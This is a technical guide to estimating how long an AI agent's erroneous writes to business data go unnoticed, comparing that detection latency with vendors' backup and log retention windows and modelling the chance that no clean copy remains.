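People notice a wrong value when they use it and the result conflicts with something they know. How long an error goes unnoticed therefore depends on when this next happens for that kind of data. For example, if an agent enters the wrong bank account number for a supplier, the error does no harm until the company next pays that supplier, so the time between payments is a starting estimate of how long it will go unnoticed.

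Each field that the agent can write needs its own estimate, since one record can hold a price that someone reads every day and a renewal date that matters once in three years. The estimate should run until the next event that could reveal a wrong value, such as a payment run, a month-end close, an audit or a failover (a switch to a standby system). Whoever makes the estimate needs to check that the event would really reveal the error. A payment run that sends money to the wrong account finishes without reporting an error, and the company learns of the mistake only when the supplier complains, so the estimate should include the time until the complaint.

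If *I* is the interval between two such events and *D* is the time from the event until someone recognises the error, then

*L* ≈ *I* + *D*

The estimate uses the whole interval between events because an error that begins just after an event goes unnoticed the longest, and undoing it requires the oldest backup. An error that begins at a random moment goes unnoticed for only half the interval on average.

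The three examples below use invented numbers that an organisation would replace with its own.

#### A supplier's bank account

A company pays its suppliers every Friday. One Friday evening, after the payments have gone out, an agent replaces a packaging firm's account number with another supplier's. The next payment goes to the wrong firm seven days later, and the packaging firm calls five days after that to ask where its money is. The estimated time to notice the error is 7 + 5 = 12 days.

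The same table also includes the company's insurer, which the company pays once a year. If the agent makes the same mistake in the insurer's record, the estimate is 365 + 5 = 370 days. The estimate depends on the time between payments to one supplier, which is easy to overlook because the payment run is weekly. A company that keeps backups of this table for a month could undo errors in the records it uses often, but not in those it uses rarely.

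#### The department on an invoice

An agent posts a €4,000 invoice to the wrong department on the first day of a month with 31 days. The accountants close the books and send each manager a statement of costs ten days after the month ends. A manager sees a cost that isn't theirs and asks about it, so the error goes unnoticed for an estimated 31 + 10 = 41 days.

This depends on the manager, because the invoice is in the books and the company's total is right, so the close itself won't reveal the error. If the amount is €40, the manager probably won't ask about it. The next chance to catch the error is then the annual audit, but auditors check only a sample. If they check 60 of 12,000 invoices, the chance that they pick one particular wrong invoice is 0.5%. If the agent has posted 1,000 invoices wrongly, the chance that they pick at least one is more than 99%. The audit is therefore likely to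 expose a mistake that the agent repeats all year, but very unlikely to expose an isolated one.

#### A setting on the standby database

While tidying a configuration file, an agent lowers a standby database's user limit from 500 to 50. The standby sits idle and shows as healthy. The company practises a failover once a year, and the agent made the change the day after the last practice. At the next one, the standby rejects most of the users within minutes. The estimated time to notice the error is a year, since *D* is close to zero.

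If the company never practises, the next event to expose the error will be a real breakdown, and nobody can predict when that will happen. Google compares such systems to a light bulb that has already failed by the time someone flicks the switch.

The results differ by a factor of 30:

| Data | Exposing event | Interval *I* | Time to recognise *D* | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account, supplier paid weekly | Payment, then a complaint | 7 days | 5 days | 12 days |
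| Department on a large invoice | Manager reads the monthly statement | 31 days | 10 days | 41 days |
| Setting on a standby database | Yearly failover practice | 365 days | Minutes | 365 days |

Some data has no event that would expose an error. Nobody may ever check an old customer note, or one row in a large statistical dataset, for accuracy. The method gives no estimate for such data, which shows where the organisation has to create a check or accept that some errors will be permanent.

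#### When the event misses the error

The fraud figures suggest that the interval between checks usually underestimates how long an error will go unnoticed. The frauds that reconciliation exposed had lasted a median of eight months, whereas a monthly check that always worked would find every false entry within about a month.

If each event catches a given wrong value with probability *p*, independently of the earlier events, the share of errors that survive *k* events is (1 − *p*)^*k*. If the manager in the invoice example spots a wrong cost half the time, 50% of the errors survive the first statement, 25% the second and 3% the fifth. To cover all but a few per cent of these errors, the company should count five months and ten days instead of 41 days.

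Assuming independence is optimistic, because a manager who did not question a cost in March is more likely to accept it in April, when it looks normal. Some errors, like the €40 invoice, also escape a given check every time, so their *p* is zero. It is safer to separate the errors that an event can catch from those it cannot, and to look for a different event for the second group.

### Why past incidents give too short an estimate

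An organisation that has already found some of its agents' errors can measure how long each one went unnoticed. These measurements are better evidence than any comparison with fraud or intruders, but they are always biased towards shorter times because they leave out the errors that are taking longest to find.

The bias is worst for new agents, because an agent that has worked for six months cannot have a recorded latency longer than six months. Statisticians call this right truncation. Suppose people find half of an agent's errors after one month and the other half after twelve. Six months after the agent starts work, every error on record has a latency of one month, and nobody could tell from the record that the other half exist.

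The published figures have the same flaw. ACFE's cases include only fraud that someone discovered, and it warns that concealment may make the true extent of fraud impossible to measure. The longest latency in Wu's study of a personal assistant system was 60 days, but the study covered only eight weeks of incidents.

When logs are short-lived, an investigator who cannot find the first wrong write may date the error from the oldest surviving log entry, so the recorded latency can never exceed the age of the log. Mandiant found that intruders using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them lasting hidden access, went undetected for an average of 393 days, and notes that the usual 90 days of logs cannot show how they got in. In some of Sophos' cases, firewalls had kept logs for only seven days, or even 24 hours. If a 90-day log does not reach back to the first wrong write, the organisation should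 record the latency as "at least 90 days" instead of 90.

#### Correcting the record

The correction starts by grouping errors by the date they occurred instead of the date they were found. Suppose an agent updates a product catalogue on the first day of each quarter. On 31 December the company counts the errors it has found from each update and records how long each took to find. The numbers are again invented.

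| Update | Found in months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 22 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 42 |
| 1 April | 18 | 11 | 5 | not yet known | 34 |
| 1 July | 21 | 10 | not yet known | not yet known | 31 |
| 1 October | 19 | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known | 19 |
| All | 80 | 30 | 12 | 4 | 126 |

Of the 126 errors, 16 (13%) took more than six months to find. This share is probably too low, because all four updates contribute errors that people found quickly, but only the January and April updates are old enough to contain ones that took over six months.

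To correct for this, the company compares only updates of sufficient age at each step:

- For the January, April and July updates, people had found 61 errors after three months and 91 after six. The total grew by a factor of 91/61, or about 1.49.
- For January and April, the total grew from 60 errors after six months to 72 after nine, a factor of 1.20.
- For January alone, it grew from 38 after nine months to 42 after twelve, a factor of about 1.11.

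The first three months therefore account for 1/(1.49 × 1.20 × 1.11), or about 51%, of the errors that people find within a year, and the first six months for 1/(1.20 × 1.11), or about 75%. The other 25% or so take more than six months to find, nearly twice the share in the raw record.

The same factors give the number of errors that are still hidden. People have found 19 errors from the October update so far and should find about 38 within a year of its date. The count for the July update should rise from 31 to about 41, and the count for April from 34 to about 38. On 31 December the catalogue thus contains roughly 32 wrong entries from these updates that people will probably find within the next nine months. Insurers use this arithmetic, known as the chain-ladder method, to estimate claims for accidents that have happened but have not yet been reported.

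The method assumes that later errors surface at the same pace as earlier ones. If the company introduced a new check in August, the January update no longer predicts how quickly errors from the October one will surface. The last factor is also based on only four late errors, so the true growth in those three months could easily be half or twice the 11% the company measured.

#### Errors older than the record

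The oldest update in the catalogue example is a year old, so the calculation covers only errors that people find within a year. It cannot show how many errors remain undiscovered in the January update.

Someone has to look for the errors that nobody has noticed. The company could draw a random sample of the agent's old changes and compare each with its source, such as the manufacturer's data sheet. Suppose the January update changed 10,000 entries, people have since corrected the 42 errors they found, and a reviewer checks 300 of the entries and finds three still wrong. That 1% error rate suggests about 100 hidden errors in the whole update. Because the estimate rests on only three errors, the true number could be from about 20 to 290.

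If about 100 errors remain unfound, the agent made about 142 errors in January, and people found 42 of them within a year. More than half of the errors then went unnoticed for over a year, although most of those in the raw record were found within three months. Finding no errors in a sample would not prove that the update was clean, because even if all 300 sampled entries were correct, up to about 1% of the rest, or as many as 100 entries, could still be wrong.

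A reviewer can check a few hundred old changes in a few days, and the organisation can add to that evidence by planting known errors and timing their discovery. It should keep the full distribution of latencies, not just the median, because the chance that no clean copy is left depends on the slowest cases. For every error it finds, it should also record when the error began, when it was recognised and what event exposed it. After a year or two, these records show how often each kind of event exposes an error, and measurements can replace the guesses for *p* and *D*.

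## Finding out how far back each system can be restored

An organisation has to estimate its detection latency, but it can measure its recovery window by restoring old data and seeing how far back it can go. This test is more reliable than a policy document, which may list 30 days for all business data even though an agent writes to several products that keep old data for different lengths of time and delete it under different rules.

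### Listing the stores and testing each one

The list of systems should start from the agent's accounts and access keys, because a list that starts from the backup system leaves out every store that nobody added to it. For each account, an engineer writes down every place where it can create, change or delete data, including places it can reach only through a group with wider permissions. The list should also include stores that receive the agent's data indirectly. If a nightly job copies customer records from the sales software into a data warehouse (a database for analysing large amounts of data), a wrong value ends up in both, and each has its own recovery window.

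The engineer then takes the same steps for each store:

1. Read the retention setting in the live system.
2. Ask for data from older and older dates until the request fails.
3. Restore the oldest state that works into a separate copy, and check that the application can load it.
4. Look in that copy for a value that someone has since overwritten, and compare it with a paper or other outside record.
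5. Find the oldest log entry that shows which account made a change.
6. Write down the age of the restored copy, the age of the log entry, the date of the test and the names of those who can change the retention setting.

In step 4 the value must be one that somebody changed, not a deleted record, because some products can restore deleted data but not overwritten data.

*Understanding & using Time Travel*, a page in Snowflake's manual, explains how to do the first two steps in Snowflake, a widely used data warehouse. The command that lists tables also shows each table's retention period in days. If the account has a minimum period as well, the longer of the two applies. A query for a time outside the period returns an error, so trying older dates shows where the period actually ends.

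### Default and maximum windows

Two otherwise identical databases can have different restore windows if they were created in different ways. Amazon's hosted database service, RDS, keeps automated backups for seven days by default if an engineer creates the database in the web console. AWS's *Backup retention period* lists a default of only one day if a command or a program creates it, which is how scripts and agents normally do it.

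Data warehouses keep earlier versions of each table so that users can query it as it was at a past moment. Snowflake's Standard edition keeps these versions for at most one day. The Enterprise edition can keep them for up to 90 days, but the limit is still one day for "transient" tables, including any that an agent creates.

BigQuery, Google's warehouse, keeps old versions of data for at most seven days. According to Google Cloud's *Data retention with time travel and fail-safe*, Google then holds the data for another seven days in a "fail-safe" store, which customers can reach only after Google's support staff grant access. Google describes this recovery for tables and sections of tables that someone deleted or replaced entirely, so an inventory should count seven days for a changed value, not 14. Snowflake customers also can't query or restore old data themselves once it moves to fail-safe.

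Databricks, a company whose software stores and analyses large datasets, and Amazon's S3 Tables both keep old table versions as files until a clean-up job removes them. Databricks' *Work with table history* does not recommend using this history as a long-term backup. AWS's *Maintenance for tables* gives a default retention period of 120 hours for S3 Tables. This matches the five days in the *Configuration* page for version 1.4.2 of Apache Iceberg, the open table format that S3 Tables uses.

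Object storage holds whole files in containers called buckets. An Amazon S3 bucket keeps no earlier versions until someone turns on versioning, according to AWS, so by default an agent that overwrites a file destroys the old one. Google Cloud by default keeps deleted and overwritten files for a set period, a feature called soft delete. Microsoft offers soft delete and versioning for Azure storage, but customers must turn them on. Azure accounts with a "hierarchical namespace", which arranges files in true folders, cannot use versioning, and their soft delete covers only deletions, so neither feature can restore a file that an agent overwrote.

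Business software often has a recycle bin, but it holds only deleted records. It can help restore customers that an agent deleted, but it can't undo a change to their tax codes. Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records, keeps deleted records for 15 days, according to Flosum, which sells software to Salesforce customers.

A version-control system such as Git keeps every committed version of a configuration, with its date and author, unless someone rewrites the history or deletes the repository. When an agent changes a setting directly in a live console, the repository may still contain the correct value, so the engineer should compare it with the live one. If the old value was never committed, the engineer can recover it only from the console's own history, if it has one, or from an earlier export of the settings.

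| Kind of store | Product | Default | Maximum | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed database | Amazon RDS | 1 day by command or program, 7 days by console | 35 days | AWS, March 2026 |
| Data warehouse | Snowflake | 1 day | 1 day (Standard), 90 days (Enterprise) | Snowflake, June 2026 |
| Data warehouse | BigQuery | 7 days | 7 days | Google Cloud, October 2026 |
| Table format | Databricks tables | 7 days | Adjustable, no limit given | Databricks, February 2026 |
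| Table format | Amazon S3 Tables | 5 days | Adjustable; one example uses 104 days | AWS, August 2026 |
| Object storage | Amazon S3 versioning | Off | Until a person or rule deletes the version | AWS, undated |
| Object storage | Google Cloud Storage soft delete | 7 days | 90 days | Google Cloud, June 2026 |
| Object storage | Azure Blob soft delete | Off | 365 days | Microsoft, undated |
| Object storage | Azure Blob versioning | Off | Until a person or rule deletes the version | Microsoft, undated |
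| Business software | Salesforce recycle bin, deleted records only | 15 days | 30 days, on request | Flosum, undated |
| Configuration | Git repository | All committed versions | All committed versions | General behaviour of Git |
| Configuration | Live console only | Often none | Depends on the product | No general figure |

None of the default restore windows for databases, warehouses or table formats exceeds seven days. In the earlier example of the supplier's bank account, the estimated latency was 12 days, even for a supplier that the company pays every week.

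### Why the real window can be shorter than the setting

Some rules keep a fixed number of copies instead of a fixed number of days. AWS's *NoncurrentVersionExpiration* describes an S3 rule that can keep up to 100 old versions of a file and permanently delete the rest. Suppose a company applies this rule to a contract register and sets surplus versions to be deleted after one day. If employees save the register once a day, 100 versions reach back about 100 days. If an agent starts saving it 20 times a day, they reach back only about five days, so the agent's own saves push out the clean copy even though the rule hasn't changed. Tables can change even faster. Cloudera's *Expire snapshots feature* notes that a table updated every minute has 1,440 snapshots a day. At that rate, the last 100 would cover less than two hours.

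Extra snapshots can also use up a quota. AWS allows 100 manual snapshots of RDS databases per region, not counting automated backups. An agent that takes one before each of its ten daily jobs reaches the limit in ten days. Somebody has to delete old snapshots to make room, and the oldest are the most likely to predate an error.

Clean-up jobs remove old versions to save space. By default, Databricks runs predictive optimization on the tables it manages, which deletes files that the current table has not used for seven days. Customers who want a longer window should change that period before they enable the feature, according to Databricks' *Predictive optimization for Unity Catalog managed tables*. The table's history lists 30 days of versions by default, but the files behind most of them may be gone. Recent releases of the software also block queries for anything older than the file-retention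 period, even if the files still exist.

On Databricks' user forum, vidya_kothavale asked why they couldn't access an old version of one managed table when their other tables didn't have this problem. An engineer who tested only one of the other tables and assumed the rest matched would have recorded the wrong restore window for the first.

Backups occasionally reach further back than the retention setting suggests, but only by accident. S3 Tables does not support retention periods set in a table's Iceberg properties. If such a property exists, the automatic clean-up fails and no snapshot expires. An engineer who removes the property to fix the failure also restarts deletion, and with the default settings every snapshot older than five days is then due for deletion. RDS makes no automated backups of a stopped database and doesn't count the stopped time towards the retention period, so its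 backups may reach further back than 35 days, with a gap for the time the database was stopped.

Old versions also disappear because storing them costs money. S3 stores each version as a complete file, so three versions cost as much as three files. BigQuery often has to keep a whole block of data because one cell in it changed. An agent that makes many small edits therefore raises the storage bill, and the providers suggest lowering it by keeping less. Microsoft recommends a policy that automatically deletes old versions, and AWS describes one that keeps only the newest few. Google Cloud notes that a shorter BigQuery window saves money under one of its two billing models. This advice is reasonable for protecting against recent accidents, but the person who pays the storage bill may follow it without telling the person who wrote the retention policy.

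Moving data to a new system restarts the restore window from zero. If a company moves to a new RDS database on 1 June and sets the retention period to 35 days, the oldest restore point on 10 June is nine days old, and anything older exists only in the old database's backups. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* explains that whoever deletes the old database can choose to keep its automated backups for as many days as its retention period. AWS does not offer this choice for Multi-AZ clusters, which run copies of a database in several data centres.

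Lengthening the retention period doesn't bring back versions that have already expired, and shortening it can remove existing ones. In Snowflake's example, a customer who increases retention from 10 days to 20 keeps current versions for longer but cannot recover any that had already passed the 10-day limit. A customer who reduces it from 10 days to one loses access to everything from days 2 to 10 once a background process has run. If someone then restores the 10-day setting, the table needs another nine days to regain its full window. A change at the account level applies to every database and table that has no retention period of its own.

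In some products, deleting the database or project that holds the data can shorten or end the period in which it can be restored. Snowflake keeps the tables in a deleted database only as long as the database itself, so a table with a 90-day period in a database with a one-day period is gone after a day, unless someone deleted the table separately first. In Google Cloud, soft delete cannot restore any bucket in a deleted project. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) argues that backups in the same account, under the same roles as the agent, are not enough as a last resort. Snowflake has an interest in this argument because it sells unalterable backups, but the behaviour of both products supports it. The inventory should record whether each system's data could still be restored for the full period after its database, account or project was deleted.

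Linked tables can be restored together only as far back as the shortest retention period among them. If a company keeps past versions of its orders for 90 days but of its customer records for only one day, it can restore an order as it stood two months ago, but not the customer details from that time. In Snowflake, copying a whole database as of a past date fails if any current table lacks versions from that date. An option skips those tables, but leaves the copy incomplete.

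### Logs have a window of their own

A clean copy contains the old values but doesn't show which of the later changes were wrong. To identify those changes, engineers need a log of the agent's writes, and logs also expire.

Suppose an agent starts writing wrong prices into a product table, and someone notices 60 days later. The company keeps backups for 90 days and logs for 30. A comparison of a clean backup with the current table shows 9,000 changed prices, of which the agent changed 400 and employees changed the rest. With a complete log, the company could find the 400 in one search, but its log covers only the last 30 days. If the changes came at a steady pace, about 4,500 were made before then, and the company can't tell which of those the agent made. Someone has to check them all against suppliers' price lists or restore them all and lose the employees' work. The company also can't see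 when the agent first wrote a wrong price, so it may not know which backups are clean.

Losing the copies before the log is usually less serious. The company can still list the records the agent changed and correct them from contracts, invoices or other sources. If the log contains the old values, the company can restore them from the log.

By default, Databricks keeps a table's history for 30 days but its old data files for only seven. For each write, the history records the user, the time, the type of operation, the condition that selected the rows and often the number of rows, but not the old values. Twenty days after an agent changed 400 prices, an engineer could see that it had changed them but not what they had been.

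Salesforce can record changes to chosen fields. The standard history covers up to 20 fields per record type and lasts 18 to 24 months, according to Salesforce's *Field Audit Trail*. The extended version covers up to 200 fields and keeps entries until someone deletes them. Eighteen months is longer than most restore windows, but the history omits untracked fields. An administrator should check which of the fields the agent can write are tracked.

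Other logs have their own default retention periods, and a log's oldest entry is better evidence of how far back it goes than the manual. Mandiant describes 90 days as usual, which would be long enough for the misposted invoice in the earlier example (41 days) but not for the standby database's setting (a year).

A log is also of little use if it doesn't distinguish the agent's changes from people's. When an agent works under an employee's login, its changes appear under that employee's name. Giving each agent its own account solves this. Databricks lets a program attach a note to each write. If the note includes the number of the agent's run, an engineer can find every write from a faulty run. CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, also records the automatic clean-up of S3 Tables, so an engineer can see when the system removed a snapshot.

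### An inventory for an invented company

A hypothetical kitchen equipment wholesaler uses agents to update supplier accounts, sales figures, contracts, customer records and database settings. Under its policy, every system should have 30 days of backups. An engineer tests all five stores and estimates the latency for each as in the earlier examples. The numbers are invented, except for the products' own limits.

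| Store | Recovery window | Log window | Estimated latency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier accounts in Amazon RDS | 20 days | 90 days | 12 days for weekly suppliers, 370 for yearly ones | **Copies and log** for yearly suppliers |
| Sales tables in Databricks | 7 days | 30 days | 41 days | **Copies and log** |
| Contract register in Amazon S3 | 5 days | 180 days | 95 days | **Copies** |
| Customer records in Salesforce | 18 months for 20 tracked fields, none for 14 others | The same | 112 days | **Copies and log** for 14 fields |
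| Standby database's settings, in a live console | None | 90 days | 365 days | **Copies and log** |

The supplier database is set to keep backups for 35 days, but it can be restored only to a point in the last 20 days, because the company then moved it to a new instance and did not keep the old instance's backups. It will reach the full 35 days in about two weeks. That is ample for the suppliers the company pays every Friday, but not enough for the insurer, which it pays once a year.

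The contract register keeps 100 versions, and the agent saves it 20 times a day, so the history goes back only about five days. The legal team reviews the register every quarter, and by then no clean version is left. The log still lists every change the agent made, so the team can find those entries and correct them from the signed contracts. This takes staff time, but no information is lost.

In Salesforce, the agent can write to 34 fields of a customer record, but the company tracks changes to only 20 of them. The engineer confirmed that the history has the old values of the tracked fields, so the company can undo errors in those. The tax code is one of the other 14, and a wrong one goes unnoticed until the accountants prepare the quarterly tax return. The company can then ask the customer for the right code, but it cannot tell which other customers' codes are wrong.

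The company should extend the restore window for the sales tables first, even though it is already longer than the contract register's. The tables include forecasts that managers typed in and that exist nowhere else, and when a manager questions a figure after 41 days, both the old version and the record of who changed it are gone.

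## Calculating the chance that no clean copy is left

The kitchen equipment wholesaler compared each recovery window with a single estimate of the latency, but latencies vary widely, even within one table. A customer may report one wrong price the next morning, while another wrong price stays in the catalogue for two years. An organisation that knows its recovery window therefore needs to estimate what share of errors will go unnoticed for longer than that.

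A clean copy survives if the detection latency *L* is shorter than the recovery window *W*. The chance that it has already expired is therefore

*P*(*L* > *W*)

which is the share of errors that people recognise only after more than *W* days. An organisation with a good record of past errors can simply count them. If 12 of its last 100 errors took more than 90 days to recognise, a 90-day window would have lost the clean copy for 12% of them.

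Most records are too short for this, especially when the agent is new. To go beyond the record, the organisation has to assume a shape for the distribution of latencies, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. The calculation also covers only errors that someone eventually notices, and no retention period will help with the rest.

### If the chance of discovery is the same every day

The simplest assumption is that people have the same chance of finding a hidden error on every day that it stays hidden. Half of the errors then come to light within the median latency *m*, half of the remainder within another *m* days, and so on. After *W* days, the number of hidden errors has halved *W*/*m* times, so

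*P*(*L* > *W*) = 2^(−*W*/*m*)

This is an exponential distribution, which statisticians usually write in terms of the mean latency, as e^(−*W*/mean). The mean is about 1.44 times the median.

Suppose the median time to detect an error is 14 days, the figure Mandiant reports for intruders' dwell time. With 30 days of backups, the number of hidden errors halves 30/14 = 2.14 times before the clean copy expires, so no clean copy is left in 2^(−2.14), or about 23%, of cases. With 90 days, the number halves 6.43 times and the share falls to about 1.2%.

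A median of 14 days is optimistic for business records that nobody monitors, so the second example uses 60 days. Nobody has published a median latency for agents' errors, so this is an assumption, loosely based on the 60-day figure from Google, which implies that the median there is 60 days or less. With a 60-day median, 90 days of backups leave about 35% of errors without a clean copy, and 30 days leave about 71%.

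The formula also gives the window needed for a chosen risk *ε*:

*W* = *m* × log₂(1/*ε*)

For a risk of 1%, log₂(100) is 6.64, so the window has to be 6.64 times the median. That is 93 days for a median of 14 days and about 400 days for a median of 60. Halving the risk lengthens the window by one median, or 14 days in the first case and 60 in the second.

The agent in the earlier example wrote about one wrong record a day, or 365 a year. If people eventually notice all of them and the company keeps 90 days of backups, about four of those records will have no clean copy left at a median latency of 14 days, and about 129 at a median of 60 days.

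### If some errors take much longer

The chance of discovering an error falls as it ages, because people find the easy errors first. If the chance were constant, people would be as likely to find a year-old error tomorrow as one that an agent made this morning. Errors still hidden after a year are mostly ones that no routine event exposes, such as a wrong renewal date in a ten-year contract, so a few latencies are far longer than the rest.

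The lognormal distribution is a common way to describe such a long tail. The logarithms of the latencies follow a bell curve, and a number *σ* (sigma) sets how widely they spread. With a median of 14 days and *σ* = 1.5, about two-thirds of the latencies lie between 3 and 63 days, and about one in 40 is longer than 265 days. The share longer than *W* is

*P*(*L* > *W*) = 1 − Φ(ln(*W*/*m*)/*σ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. For a 90-day window, 90/14 is 6.43, its natural logarithm is 1.86, and dividing by 1.5 gives 1.24. About 11% of a bell curve lies above 1.24, so the clean copy has expired in 11% of cases. The exponential distribution with the same median gave 1.2%.

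| Recovery window | Exponential, median 14 days | Long-tailed, median 14 days | Exponential, median 60 days (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 71% | 68% | 92% |
| 30 days | 23% | 31% | 71% |
| 90 days | 1.2% | 11% | 35% |
| 180 days | 0.01% | 4.4% | 13% |
| 365 days | Under 0.01% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Window for a 1% risk | 93 days | 459 days | 399 days |

The two distributions with a 14-day median give nearly the same risk for a one-week window, but they diverge at the longer windows that matter when choosing retention. Under the exponential assumption, extending the window from 90 to 180 days almost eliminates the risk. With the long tail, a 4.4% risk remains at 180 days, and reducing it to 1% requires 15 months of backups, compared with three months under the exponential assumption.

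Published figures support both shapes. Intruders' dwell times have an even longer tail than the table's long-tailed column. About 38% of Mandiant's cases lasted more than 30 days and 12% lasted more than six months, compared with 31% and 4.4% in that column. A *σ* between 2.2 and 2.5 would fit Mandiant's cases better. With 90 days of backups, no clean copy would then be left in at least 20% of cases.

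The durations of the fraud cases in the ACFE survey, on the other hand, are close to exponential. An exponential distribution with the same 12-month median would have 25% of cases last more than two years and 3% more than five, and the survey found 22% and 5%. The difficulty is the long median. If errors in financial records took as long to surface as these frauds, 90 days of backups would leave 84% of the errors without a clean copy, and reducing that to 1% would require more than six years of backups.

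### Why a retention period based on the median fails

If backups are kept only for the median detection time, no clean copy is left for half of all errors, because half take longer than the median to surface. How much a longer window helps depends on how long the slower half take, which can't be worked out from the median. A median of 14 days is therefore not enough to show that 30 days of backups leave a comfortable margin.

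A table often contains several kinds of error, and the median time to discovery then describes only the most common kind. In the earlier supplier example, the company paid most suppliers every Friday and its insurer once a year, and a firm that wasn't paid complained five days later. Suppose 90% of an agent's wrong account numbers belong to weekly suppliers and 10% to yearly ones, and that the errors occur at random times. The company would discover the weekly errors after 5 to 12 days and the yearly ones after 5 to 370 days.

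The median for the whole table is about nine days. A 90-day window is ten times as long, but it still loses the clean copy for 77% of the errors in yearly accounts. Extending the window from 30 days to 90 reduces the loss across all errors only from 9.3% to 7.7%, because almost every error the extension could rescue is in a yearly account. A 371-day window would eliminate the loss. The company would see this if it made a separate estimate for each group, but it could conclude from the median alone that two weeks were enough.

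The measured median is also likely to be too low, because it leaves out errors that are still hidden. If the measured median is 14 days but the true median is 28, the risk with a 90-day window under an exponential model is 11% instead of 1.2%.

To limit the risk to 1%, the organisation needs a window longer than 99% of its latencies. The 99th percentile is much harder to measure than the median. In a record of 100 errors, it depends on the one or two that took longest to detect, and a single error discovered next month could double it. An organisation with few recorded errors should therefore calculate the window under several assumptions, as in the table, and treat the spread of results as the uncertainty.

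### Keeping a fixed number of copies

Engineers who run long simulations on supercomputers have a similar problem, because a hardware fault can silently corrupt the results. The program regularly saves its entire state as a checkpoint, and after an error it goes back to an earlier checkpoint and repeats the work from there. A checkpoint may take up several terabytes, so the system keeps only the most recent ones.

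Lu, Zheng and Chien (2013), in *When is multi-version checkpointing needed?*, studied errors that occur at random times and are detected after a random delay. They found that a system may need from two to more than a dozen checkpoints to cover enough of these errors. They also derived a formula for the best time between checkpoints, which increases with the detection delay.

Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, proved that formula wrong. If the system keeps every checkpoint, the best interval is approximately

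√(2*C* × *μ*) + *C*

where *C* is the time it takes to save a checkpoint and *μ* is the mean time between errors. The delay before detection drops out because each error costs that delay once, however far apart the checkpoints are. The same holds for business backups as long as nobody limits their number. An organisation can decide how often to copy its data without knowing its detection latency, which matters only for how long it keeps the copies.

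The delay matters again when the system keeps only the last *k* checkpoints, since the last good one may be gone by the time the error surfaces. Aupy and colleagues calculate that, for a given error, the chance of this is at most

e^(−(*k* − 1)*T*/*μ*_d)

where

- *k* is the number of checkpoints that the system keeps,
- *T* is the time from one checkpoint to the next, and
- *μ*_d is the mean delay between an error and its detection.

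This is the exponential formula again, with a window of (*k* − 1)*T*. The window is *k* − 1 intervals instead of *k* because an error can occur just before the next checkpoint is due, when the last good checkpoint is already almost one interval old.

In one example, a machine has 100,000 components that each fail on average once in 100 years, so an error occurs about every 8.8 hours. The mean delay before detection is one-thirtieth of that, or 17.5 minutes. The system keeps three checkpoints and takes ten minutes to save each one, which makes the best interval about 100 minutes. The exponent is then 2 × 100/17.5 = 11.4, so the chance that a given error is irrecoverable is e^(−11.4), or about 0.001%. Over a ten-day run with many errors, the chance that at least one is irrecoverable is 1 in 2,617.

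If the team then makes saving ten times faster, the best interval for speed drops to about 32 minutes, so the three checkpoints cover much less time. The exponent falls to about 3.7, and the chance that any given error is irrecoverable rises to about 2.6%. Over the ten days, the chance of an irrecoverable error rises to one in two. Going back to 111 minutes between checkpoints reduces that ten-day chance to 1 in 10,000, but raises the share of machine time lost to saving and repeated work from under 10% to 15%.

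The contract register in Amazon S3 lost its clean versions the same way once the agent began saving the file 20 times a day.

The *k* − 1 also matters when backups are far apart. With 30 daily copies and a median latency of 14 days, the bound is 24%, close to the 23% for a full 30-day window. With four quarterly copies and a 60-day median, the bound counts only three intervals, or 270 days, and gives 4.4%, while a full 360-day window would give 1.6%. The true risk lies between these two figures and depends on when in the quarter the errors begin.

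#### What does not carry over to business records

When all the checkpoints are corrupt, a simulation can start again from its original input. Even if each run has a one-in-two risk of irrecoverable failure, the simulation needs two attempts on average and loses machine time. A company can't repeat a year of phone calls, negotiations and managers' forecasts to find out what its records used to contain. It can rebuild some records from signed contracts or bank statements, but it can't recover information that was only in the database. A risk that is acceptable for a simulation may therefore be far too high for a customer database.

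The bound also assumes, for convenience, that detection delays are exponentially distributed. In a later chapter, *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2017) write that it is very hard to make assumptions about their distribution. If the delays have a long tail, the bound is too low, as the exponential column in the table was for 90 days.

The chapter describes an even more serious problem that keeping more checkpoints does not solve. Nobody knows when the error occurred, so nobody can tell which checkpoint is the last good one. A company is better off if its log still covers the agent's writes.

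No window brings the risk to zero under either distribution, because both allow latencies of any length. *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Benoit, Herault and colleagues, 2025) covers error checks that miss recent errors but catch them once they have grown. According to the paper, such checks can guarantee a correct result only if the delay before an error becomes detectable has a known maximum. Two checkpoints are then enough, if the time between them is just under that maximum. When a check finds nothing, the previous checkpoint must be good, because any error from before it would have had time to show.

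Few business records have such a maximum. A yearly stocktake that covers every item might come close to providing one for warehouse quantities, but nothing similar exists for a note in a customer's file.

### How much creeping corruption leaves intact

A simulation checkpoint taken after an error is useless, because one wrong number spreads into later results. But a wrong record in a database often leaves the others intact, so a backup taken partway through a gradual corruption can still repair part of the damage.

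In the case that Storware describes, with 50 days of copies, the agent stopped after two months and about half of the documents it had misfiled were beyond repair. Suppose instead that it goes on misfiling ten documents a day until someone notices on day 80. It has then misfiled 800 documents. The 500 from the last 50 days still have a correct earlier version in the backups, and the 300 from the first 30 days do not:

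- 50/80 = 62.5% of the altered records are recoverable.
- 30/80 = 37.5% are not.

In the original case the agent misfiled 600 documents, and the same 300 were lost. The recoverable share is higher when the agent carries on only because the extra 200 errors are recent enough to repair. The number of lost records therefore measures the damage better than the percentage that can be recovered.

If the corruption continues at a steady rate until someone recognises it, and the latency *L* is longer than the window *W*, the recoverable share of altered records is *W*/*L*. The number of lost records is the daily rate multiplied by (*L* − *W*). With a 50-day window and ten documents altered a day, each day of delay after the first clean copy expires makes another ten unrecoverable. A latency of 100 days would leave half of the altered documents recoverable, and a latency of a year only 14%.

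These figures depend on several assumptions. The system makes a copy every morning and keeps each one for 50 days. The agent alters each document only once. Each document existed in its correct form before the agent touched it, and the agent works at a constant pace.

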